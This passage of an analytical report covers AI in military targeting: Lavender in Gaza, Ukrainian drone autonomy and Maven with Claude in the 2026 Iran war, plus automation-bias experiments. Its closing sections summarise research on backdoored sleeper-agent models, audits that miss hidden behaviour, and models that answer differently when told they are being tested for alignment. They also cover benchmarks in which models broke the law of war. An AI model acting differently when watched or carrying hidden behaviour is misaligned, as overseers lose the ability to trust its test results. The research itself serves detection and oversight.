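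| Checks before approval | The Intelligence Directorate, through a written procedure | The army as a whole according to +972, or individual units according to Kingsley | Analysts and the intelligence officers who reviewed their work |

Field commanders could decide whether to carry out a proposed strike, but they depended on intelligence staff to identify the target and estimate civilian harm. Infantry divisions preparing to enter Gaza also had their own intelligence units, which looked for thousands of low-ranking militants in very little time.

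### How the military describes the tools

The military's fullest reply is IDF (2024), a public statement last updated on October 19, 2026. It describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence. An analyst must independently examine any suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules forbid relying on either tool alone, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

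In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which an officer described using machine learning to find "new terrorists" and said that it had worked in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Lavender and the tool in the lecture may be separate products, but the IDF's denial covered any such system. The military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

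The military also argues that the tools make targeting more accurate and have reduced harm to civilians, according to a Washington Post report carried by NZ Herald. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Post that faster targeting combined with a higher limit on civilian deaths leads to more deaths overall. Both could be true. For example, if a tool halved the number of civilians killed per strike but let the air force carry out four times as many strikes, the total would double.

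The military's reply mostly concerns its rules, but the witnesses describe practice, and a written requirement for independent examination doesn't show that an analyst with dozens of names to clear each day carried one out. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims without access to the military's systems. On the available evidence, RUSI concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

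According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior military officers had disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether anyone was scrutinizing the recommendations enough.

### New testimony in 2026

Abraham and Rachel Szor's film *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. The film's witnesses include 24 intelligence personnel, according to Refusenik's sympathetic article *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026). Anonymous officers allege that the military built civilian deaths into its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians "calculated and intentional".

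The most disputed claim is that commanders approved a strike expected to put 500 civilians at risk. The military called this "completely false" and said nobody could independently verify the witness's service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). In a fuller rebuttal on October 1, the military also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes, Ben Kimon reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). The denial about strike results conflicts with what the eleven officers told the Times about the lack of civilian casualty counts.

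Grobman (2026) argues in *NAZA's allegation of a system* that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting process and supplied intelligence and casualty estimates for decisions that other people made. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This is a fair criticism of any witness who claims to know why a commander approved a particular strike, but it doesn't affect an analyst's account of the instructions he received or the time he spent on each name.

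The military's defenders have confirmed that it set numerical limits on civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* disputes only how mechanically officers applied them. It reports that when the military sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, it never intends approval to be automatic. It also reports that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

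Other criticism concerns the software's design as well as its use. In the 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding depends partly on how units used Lavender's scores, which is still disputed.

### What anonymous witnesses can establish

The evidence for the 20-civilian order is strong. The Times checked it with several officers, some of +972's sources independently gave the same number, and the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* relayed the Times's findings, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

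Other figures have much less support. The figure of 37,000 people marked comes from four of +972's sources. The 20-second check is one officer's description of his own work, and the figure of 1,200 names added to the tracking system also comes from one officer. Those accounts show that such things could happen, but not how often they did. The Guardian's Lavender story adds no independent support because it used the same six officers.

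+972's sources also disagree about timing. One officer said the mass bombing of low-ranking militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and expanded them later. If the first officer was right, Lavender may have contributed less to the early death toll than +972 suggests.

The witnesses had reasons to stay anonymous. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has demanded criminal indictments over the film, according to Refusenik. People rarely take such a risk to tell a story they know is false, but they can still be wrong or make their own conduct look better than it was. An officer who helped to bomb hundreds of homes might find it easier to describe himself as a rubber stamp for a machine. Testimony is therefore more reliable on procedures and orders than on whether an officer felt free to refuse.

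### Did the software displace the commanders?

The order of events suggests that commanders were in charge. The military leadership raised the limit on civilian deaths within hours of the attack, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists. In the first days, the air force also used up much of the target bank that analysts had compiled before the war, so the shift to heavier bombing had begun before Lavender became an approved source of targets.

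Political leaders added to the pressure. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Halevi reported that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. By November 10, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets.

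Commanders could also slow the bombing, and nobody reports that the software hindered them. After they tightened the rules and began to save ammunition, the number of munitions used fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. According to +972's sources, the army stopped mass-producing low-ranking targets partly because of American pressure.

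Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders had already chosen the policy but could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. This is convincing for the strikes on thousands of low-ranking militants in their homes, because Israel had not routinely tracked those people before the war. It is less certain for the bombing as a whole, because an air force with enough bombs and few restrictions can destroy a city without knowing who lives there.

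Lavender took over much of the analysts' judgment, at least in the units that accepted its lists with little checking. It also helped senior officers direct many subordinates at once. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that a military can use automated targeting to control its own forces as well as to find the enemy. In Gaza, the high command could adjust thousands of strikes by changing one number, and mid-ranking officers did not have to ask permission for each strike.

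The high command's control was incomplete, however. A general who allowed 20 deaths per strike could not know whether his officers were keeping to that limit if the estimate for a house was wrong and nobody counted the dead. The engineers who chose the training data and the officers who moved the score threshold could also change who died without a new order from the high command.

This control still needed many willing people. Hundreds of intelligence officers searched for targets across several bases, other officers approved the strikes, and pilots flew them. Five senior officers described the mood after the October 7 attack with the same slang phrase for attacking without restraint. B. told +972 that everyone he worked with had lost somebody in the attack. A general who turned the same software on his own country's citizens could not count on his officers to feel that way.

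## What field commanders controlled in Ukraine and Iran

Ukrainian drone crews have more control over their equipment than Israeli officers had over the software that proposed targets in Gaza. A crew can order a drone from an online catalog, fit a new radio and decide that afternoon what to hit. American commanders in the 2026 war against Iran had far more firepower and faster software, but they relied on other offices' target files, some of which were ten years out of date.

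### Who can change a Ukrainian drone

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are assembled from commercial parts, and many run open-source flight software such as Betaflight or ArduPilot, which anyone may copy and alter. Hundreds of Ukrainian companies build them. Behind the front, brigades run workshops where technicians change radio frequencies, swap antennas and cameras, and reset what a drone does when it loses its signal. They need to do this because Russian jamming changes within weeks, and a drone with factory settings may never reach its target.

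The technicians have less control over machine vision, which companies usually sell as a closed module. A unit can install the module or leave it out, but it generally depends on the company to retrain the model inside.

Ukrainian units also buy much of their own equipment, using state budgets and private donations. In 2025 the defense ministry's procurement agency opened an online marketplace where brigades choose drones and the state pays the manufacturers.

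The points scheme also makes units compete. A unit uploads video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit receives points to spend in Brave1 Market, a government-run online store. In spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, and a heavy bomber drone called the Vampire cost 43. One unit, Magyar's Birds, had by then collected more than 16,000 points, enough for over 1,000 drones of various kinds, Politico reported.

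This rewards good crews quickly, but it also lets officials influence what crews target by setting point values. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister, told Politico that raising the reward for killing a Russian soldier from two points to six had doubled such kills within a month. He had an interest in the scheme's success, and the intensity of fighting varies from month to month. Still, it is easy to believe that crews who need drones will go after the targets that earn them. In Gaza the high command changed thousands of strikes by raising a limit, whereas a Ukrainian crew can ignore the point values and lose only points. Fedorov, the scheme's main promoter, became defense minister in January 2026 and now also oversees military purchasing.

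Delta, the system that shows Ukrainian forces the battlefield, began as a digital map and grew into a set of programs that most of the military uses, as Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues describe in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (2025). They attribute its growth partly to Ukraine's wish to control its own command software after relying on foreign companies in 2022. According to Matei and Reed in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025), two of Delta's AI tools process drone footage and detect enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once. Soldiers supply the observations, but a defense ministry team develops the software, and whoever administers the accounts can cut off a unit's access.

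Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024 as a separate military branch with its own drone brigades and regiments. Robert Brovdi, the founder of Magyar's Birds, took command in June 2025. Most drone crews still belong to ordinary brigades and take orders from those brigades' commanders. But Brovdi has said that his branch, with about 2 percent of the military's personnel, causes roughly a third of Russian losses. Even if the true share is half that, one headquarters controls a large part of Ukraine's striking power.

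| | Units at the front | Companies | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and flight software | Modify them freely | Build and repair them | Approves models for state purchase |
| Machine vision | Decide whether to use it | Write and retrain it | Pays for some of it |
| Delta | Add sightings and video | Connect some products to it | Develops it and governs access |
| Money and points | Choose what to buy | Set many of the prices | Sets point values and checks the videos |
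| Missions | Choose most short-range targets | No role | Assigns sectors and plans long-range strikes |

### Autonomy at the front

Terminal guidance was the most common form of drone autonomy in Ukraine by 2026. The pilot flies by video, marks a vehicle on the screen and confirms the choice. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle and steers the last few hundred meters, even if jamming cuts the link. Because the pilot selected the target, this would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But once the link is gone, the pilot can no longer call the drone off.

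Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The technology was spreading, but few drones had it yet. That year the software company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy. Other makers were selling their own modules, and the share of drones with autonomous guidance was probably much higher by late 2026, though how high is uncertain. Many crews instead dealt with jamming by using drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in control until impact.

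More ambitious systems seem to have remained rare. A Ukrainian company said in 2023 that its Saker Scout drone had attacked vehicles on a small scale without a human decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones. One officer told the paper that three people could run an operation that would otherwise take nine. With Swarmer's software, people still decided whether to strike, but fewer people had to agree to take part.

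### Dispersed suppliers and shared dependencies

A plotter could not take over Ukraine's drones with one malicious update. The drones run many versions of many programs, some drones never connect to a network that could deliver an update, and a technician with a laptop can erase the flight software and reinstall it. No single manufacturer could disarm the force either. Anduril has much more power over a fleet that runs on its Lattice software.

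Crews have fewer alternatives to the services they share. They rely on Delta for their view of the battlefield, on Starlink for much of their data and on the state for pay and most explosives. Many drone parts come from China. Bienvenue and colleagues report that at least 18 American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or civilian needs by February 2024. Palantir has claimed that its software drives most Ukrainian targeting, though Bienvenue and colleagues note that there is little independent verification. If Palantir is right, one company's software helps find targets for weapons assembled in many separate workshops.

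Senior commanders also keep the right to assign missions. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, publicly asked to be relieved and accused his superiors of setting senseless tasks. Controlling his unit's equipment did not give him an accepted way to refuse them.

Dispersal therefore makes it harder to seize the whole force, but it may make it easier for one unit to defy the ministry. A brigade with its own workshop, donors and stock of drones could fight for some time without the ministry's approval, unless it needed weekly software support from a central office.

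### Maven and Claude against Iran

Ukrainian crews usually find their own short-range targets, while American forces in Iran struck many targets that analysts had chosen long before. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

Officials have described Maven's role in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on March 11 that AI tools let his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The next day, Cameron Stanley said Maven could also find the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

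Anonymous sources describe a larger role for the software. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people for a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It describes Maven suggesting targets, issuing their coordinates and ranking them by importance as planners prepared for war. Air Force Times reported that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Klare writes that, after an attack, the combined system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

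Semafor describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. The sources may disagree partly because they describe the same work differently. If a planner asked Claude to summarize the files on 500 sites and put the radar stations first, one source might call that document search and another ranking targets, though either way Claude would affect what the planner reads first.

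### The pace of the strikes

The Post reported that the US had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, the twelfth day of the war, and on April 8 the White House reported more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 460 a day for the first 12 days and about 290 a day after that, compared with more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The decline fits a campaign that started with a large stock of prepared targets and then had to find more, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AI can find new ones. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from choosing a target to displaying it on a map.

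A three-star commander usually approves targets, and a more senior officer may have to approve sensitive ones, a former senior defense official told the Post. If one officer had considered the first day's targets one at a time, without sleeping, each would have received less than 90 seconds. But staffs normally vet each site long beforehand, and reviewers look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this for Minab.

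Policy also affects who can approve a strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Those changes would have given lower-ranking commanders more freedom even without Maven.

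### What is known about the Minab school

The evidence on the school strike varies a great deal in quality.

| Statement | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A US Tomahawk missile hit the school | Officials describing preliminary findings, and eight munitions experts who reviewed video of a missile hitting a nearby building | Strong |
| The strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media. Other outlets give lower totals | Firm on the scale, not on the exact number |
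| Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | Several news organizations' anonymous sources | Strong |
| An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 | The Los Angeles Times, retold by The Decoder | Moderate |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's anonymous sources | Moderate |
| AI put the school on the target list | Conflicting accounts | Unproven |
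| A particular officer approved the target | No name is public | Unknown |

People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the agency's old data. A US official gave The Intercept (2026) much the same account, without naming the agency. The Decoder relays the finding that the 2019 note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not communicate.

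Every site in the target database has a number and one agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person told the Post that, for the school, that agency was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. The target list grew by hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which left analysts less time for each old entry.

Yuan (2026), summarizing CNN's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, writes that Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to produce targets quickly, both before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts updated information on missile launchers and aircraft first because they posed the most immediate danger, and left many fixed sites for later. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed appeared in two separate databases.

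AI's role is harder to establish. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also quotes officials who told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Maven could have passed along and ranked a target that was already listed by mistake. Lawfare argues that AI can magnify existing sources of error because it lets each operator engage more targets.

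Fewer people remained who might have slowed the process. By July, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

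Central Command then controlled what others could learn about the strike. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an outside general submitted an investigation report in April and the command still held it in July. His sources said nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts examine all the evidence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced that stage and that the errors went back years. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

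### Mission command

Mission command lets subordinates choose the method. It descends from Prussian practice in the nineteenth century, when a general could not reach a distant unit in time to direct it.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep the enemy from crossing a river until dawn. Under mission command, the order states that purpose, the troops available and any limits, such as a ban on shelling a nearby village. The battalion commander decides whether to mine the bridge, shell it or occupy it. If the enemy tries to cross by boat instead, the battalion should stop the boats without waiting for permission, because doing so serves the same purpose. Under detailed command, headquarters would have told the battalion to mine the bridge and might have to issue another order about the boats.

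The arrangement breaks down when a superior doubts a subordinate's judgment and wants to approve each step.

### More freedom or more supervision?

Matei and Reed argue that AI can give junior commanders more freedom. They want detailed data to flow up from the field and short, relevant guidance to flow down, and they cite research finding that more information improves decisions only up to a point. In their opening scene, software filters terabytes of footage so that a Ukrainian captain sees a single important alert and can quickly request a strike through Delta, while analysts at headquarters study the rest.

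This is a proposal with an illustrative scene, and nobody has tested it against another way of running a brigade. One drawback, which the scene leaves out, is that whoever sets the filter decides which targets the captain can choose from, even though he can still decline the strike.

The opposite worry is that headquarters will use the same data to direct every action. Matei and Reed acknowledge that wide visibility can tempt senior leaders to supervise tactical decisions too closely. Ukrainian commanders can watch live drone video of a single squad, and Ukrainian officers have complained about superiors who do so and then give orders by radio. The main protection has been that a general can follow a few squads but not a few thousand. Software that monitors every feed and flags the unusual ones would weaken that protection.

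Bienvenue and colleagues think decisions are moving toward the front while command systems become more dependent on a few technology companies. Ukraine fits this fairly well. Crews choose their equipment and most nearby targets, while the ministry decides how much each result is worth and maintains the shared map. In Iran, the published accounts show little freedom for the people closest to the weapon. The crew that launched the Tomahawk almost certainly relied on coordinates from elsewhere and had no independent view of the school.

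The two wars differ too much to isolate the effect of AI. A crew chasing trucks ten kilometers away needs discretion, and a missile strike on a fixed site deep inside Iran needs central planning with or without a language model. The better conclusion is that shared data makes both delegated and centralized command easier, and leaders choose between them through approval levels, access rights and pressure on staffs.

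American leaders also limited what their own colleagues could see. Officials told Cohen that the Pentagon and Central Command had classified basic planning details that the services used to share. One official said that leaders would do this only if they were "bizarrely paranoid that we won't follow your orders", or did not trust their colleagues. This is one person's interpretation, but if it is right, leaders were withholding information to guard against their own side.

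### Foreign wars and struggles at home

In both wars, the forces agreed on who the enemy was and who lawfully commanded them. No Ukrainian brigade has had to choose between two people who each claimed to be commander in chief, so nobody knows whether Delta's administrators would disconnect one side in such a dispute, whether crews would obey Brovdi or their own brigade commander, or how long a workshop could keep a cut-off unit flying.

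Wars also reveal much more about the powers people use than about those they hold in reserve. An administrator who could lock out a whole division has no reason to do so while it is fighting Russians, so years of combat reporting might never mention that person.

A faction would also have different information. US analysts spent decades compiling files on Iran and still mistook a school for part of a naval base. A faction inside the Pentagon would have no such files on loyal American units, but it might not need them, because Maven needs friendly units' locations to recommend which one should carry out a strike. Anyone who kept access to the platform during a coup attempt could see at least some of the troops most likely to oppose the coup. A war against Iran cannot show whether the crews would fire on those troops.

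## Experiments on human approval and hidden behavior in models

Experiments can show how a software recommendation changes what people approve, which war reporting rarely reveals. Researchers can give people correct or wrong advice about similar targets and compare their decisions. They can also hide a behavior in a model and see whether auditors find it. Such studies bear on two assumptions behind many rules for military AI: that the person who approves a strike controls it, and that an owner would notice if someone had altered the system.

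### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. An operator may act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

Trusting automation too much or too little can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after automated identification failed in Patriot air-defense batteries. The crews normally left the batteries on automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

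Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, that was randomly correct or wrong. The instructions described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice, and did so in 23 percent of those rounds.

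People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and switching was often right because much of the advice was correct.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group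 about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Military training may explain the gap, but so may familiarity with AI tools, since the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but it means whoever certifies a system can influence how readily officers follow it.

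Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44 percent of them, there would be 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis.

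### What an approver can check

People deferred much more to a robot in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then showed one image again without its symbol and asked participants which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent, close to chance.

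Australian officer cadets, by contrast, seem to have ignored the software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets guard a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. In each video, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Labels that imitated AI object recognition had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. In one set of videos, the cadets made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so a correct label could have helped them. But the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and a study this small could miss a modest effect.

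The most likely reason the results differ is that the Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check against the robot's opinion. Many approvers at a headquarters are closer to Holbrook's participants, because their evidence reaches them through the same software that makes the recommendation. One officer in the Gaza war described a 20-second check that confirmed only that the target was a man.

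The best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve AI advice without scrutiny comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study.

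That finding is evidence against blind faith in machines, at least among these participants. It doesn't show that they would catch a bad target, since an officer can prefer human analysts and still approve whatever the analysts or the software propose. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. They also made people more willing to accept the software's advice, which gives whoever designs the explanations some influence.

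Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left humans some control. The survey measured opinions, which may not predict how officers would act with a queue of targets waiting.

People may defer less to an AI if they make their own decision before seeing its answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence for this and found that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's accuracy. The aircraft and drone-war experiments had people decide first, whereas Maven puts a box around a possible target before the analyst has formed a view. The experiments may therefore understate deference in real targeting work.

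### Language models on a planning staff

A plan is harder to check than a label on a photograph. In an April 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a US Army brigade used AI for several jobs but not for drafting courses of action. Its commander told reporters that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space (Breaking Defense, 2026). Military Strategy Magazine reports that trials with staff officers at the Army War College also found language models weak in calculation, geographic reasoning and long-term memory.

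The US Air Force reported better results from AI tools in a battle-management experiment, saying they worked faster than human planners and made fewer errors, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026). This is the service's own account, relayed by a blog. The reports may also be compatible, because matching aircraft to targets is a narrower task than planning a brigade's operation.

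According to War on the Rocks, students at the Marine Corps staff college were more likely to use language models outside their own field. An artillery officer assigned to plan supplies needs more help than a logistician but is less able to spot a mistake. This matters for control because a model's influence may be greatest where staff are least able to check its work.

The choice of model also affects the advice. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three models, all now outdated, through 90 simulated crises. Every model targeted civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. An office that chooses which model to buy is therefore also making a decision about legal risk.

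Deadlines can also change a model's behavior. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. A staff that tested a model in an unhurried exercise might learn little about the advice it would give in an emergency.

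### Would a model refuse an unlawful order?

Researchers have begun to test language models on military law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts based on US military doctrine, measuring accuracy and refusal, and found that they varied widely in how well they followed the rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that every model broke the law of armed conflict in some of its 136 scenarios. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent.

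WARBENCH also found that how often a model refused military prompts did not predict whether its answers complied with the law. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was the same as in scenarios set elsewhere. Refusals that vary with location are a poor substitute for a soldier's duty to reject a plainly unlawful order.

Both benchmarks draw mainly on the law of war, which governs how a force may fight but barely covers who may lawfully command it. A model could correctly answer every question about protecting civilians and still help an officer draft orders to surround a parliament. Testing for that would require scenarios about disputed authority at home, in which the model must judge whether the person giving instructions is entitled to give them.

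Good test results may also fail to carry over to real use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut the average from about 21 to 7, with a drop in all 20 models. The largest factor in their answers also changed, from the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence to civilian casualties for 12 models with it.

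Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence was unusually blunt and might simply have hinted at the desired answer. But testing a model openly could still mislead an official about how it will behave in a command post.

### Finding behavior that someone has hidden

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only under particular conditions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built language models with backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents", and found that standard safety training did not remove them. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a military model.

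Later work has focused on detecting hidden behavior. Auditors who can examine a model's internal activity have had better results than those who can only talk to it. The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What the owner needs | What researchers found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about its aims | Ordinary access | Direct questioning never uncovered the hidden objective in a blind audit under realistic conditions | *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) |
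| Running standard safety tests | Ordinary access and well-chosen test cases | Models with backdoors can pass | *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) |
| Looking for known signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity | Access to the internals, and some idea of what to look for | Simple detectors can find sleeper agents like those of 2024 | *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) |
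| Comparing the model with a clean one | Access to the internals of both models | The comparison can expose unusual behavior that nobody had described in advance | The same 2026 study |

The last approach deals with a weakness of most earlier detectors, which work only if the auditor already suspects a particular kind of behavior. But it needs a reference model known to be clean. A military could keep an older version for this purpose, though the comparison might miss any hidden behavior that both versions share. Even when auditors do uncover hidden behavior, it takes a lot of work.

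These results partly explain how a change secretly trained into a model could get past the Pentagon's tests, an explanation Judge Lin found missing in the Anthropic case. The Pentagon would have a better chance of finding such a change if its contracts gave auditors access to a model's internals and earlier versions.

The owner of a model can detect any change made after delivery by comparing the installed file with the approved version, as with signed aircraft software. This is much easier than finding out what the supplier put in the approved version, which the comparison doesn't show.

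### How far this applies to fielded weapons

Most of the research on hidden behavior described here concerns language models. It applies more directly to an assistant inside Maven than to a drone such as the Russian Lancet or the Ukrainian Saker Scout, which mainly needs software that recognizes objects and steers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists both drones as already deployed. Researchers have also found backdoors in image-recognition models, but a detector built for a chatbot might not work on those models.

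Ordinary failures would make tampering with a weapon harder to recognize. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that targeting software trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that such failures can be hard to detect. If a fleet of drones already misses many of its targets, a few deliberate misses would look accidental.

The approval experiments are limited in a different way, because they were short and no lives were at stake. Participants made ten or twelve decisions, while an analyst may use the same platform for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias among people whose automated aid was consistently very accurate, so trust could grow with experience until a rare error goes unnoticed. They also point out that a military's procedures could require staff to trust software more than it deserves. Testing individual officers would not predict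 the resulting mistakes, because they would come from the organization.

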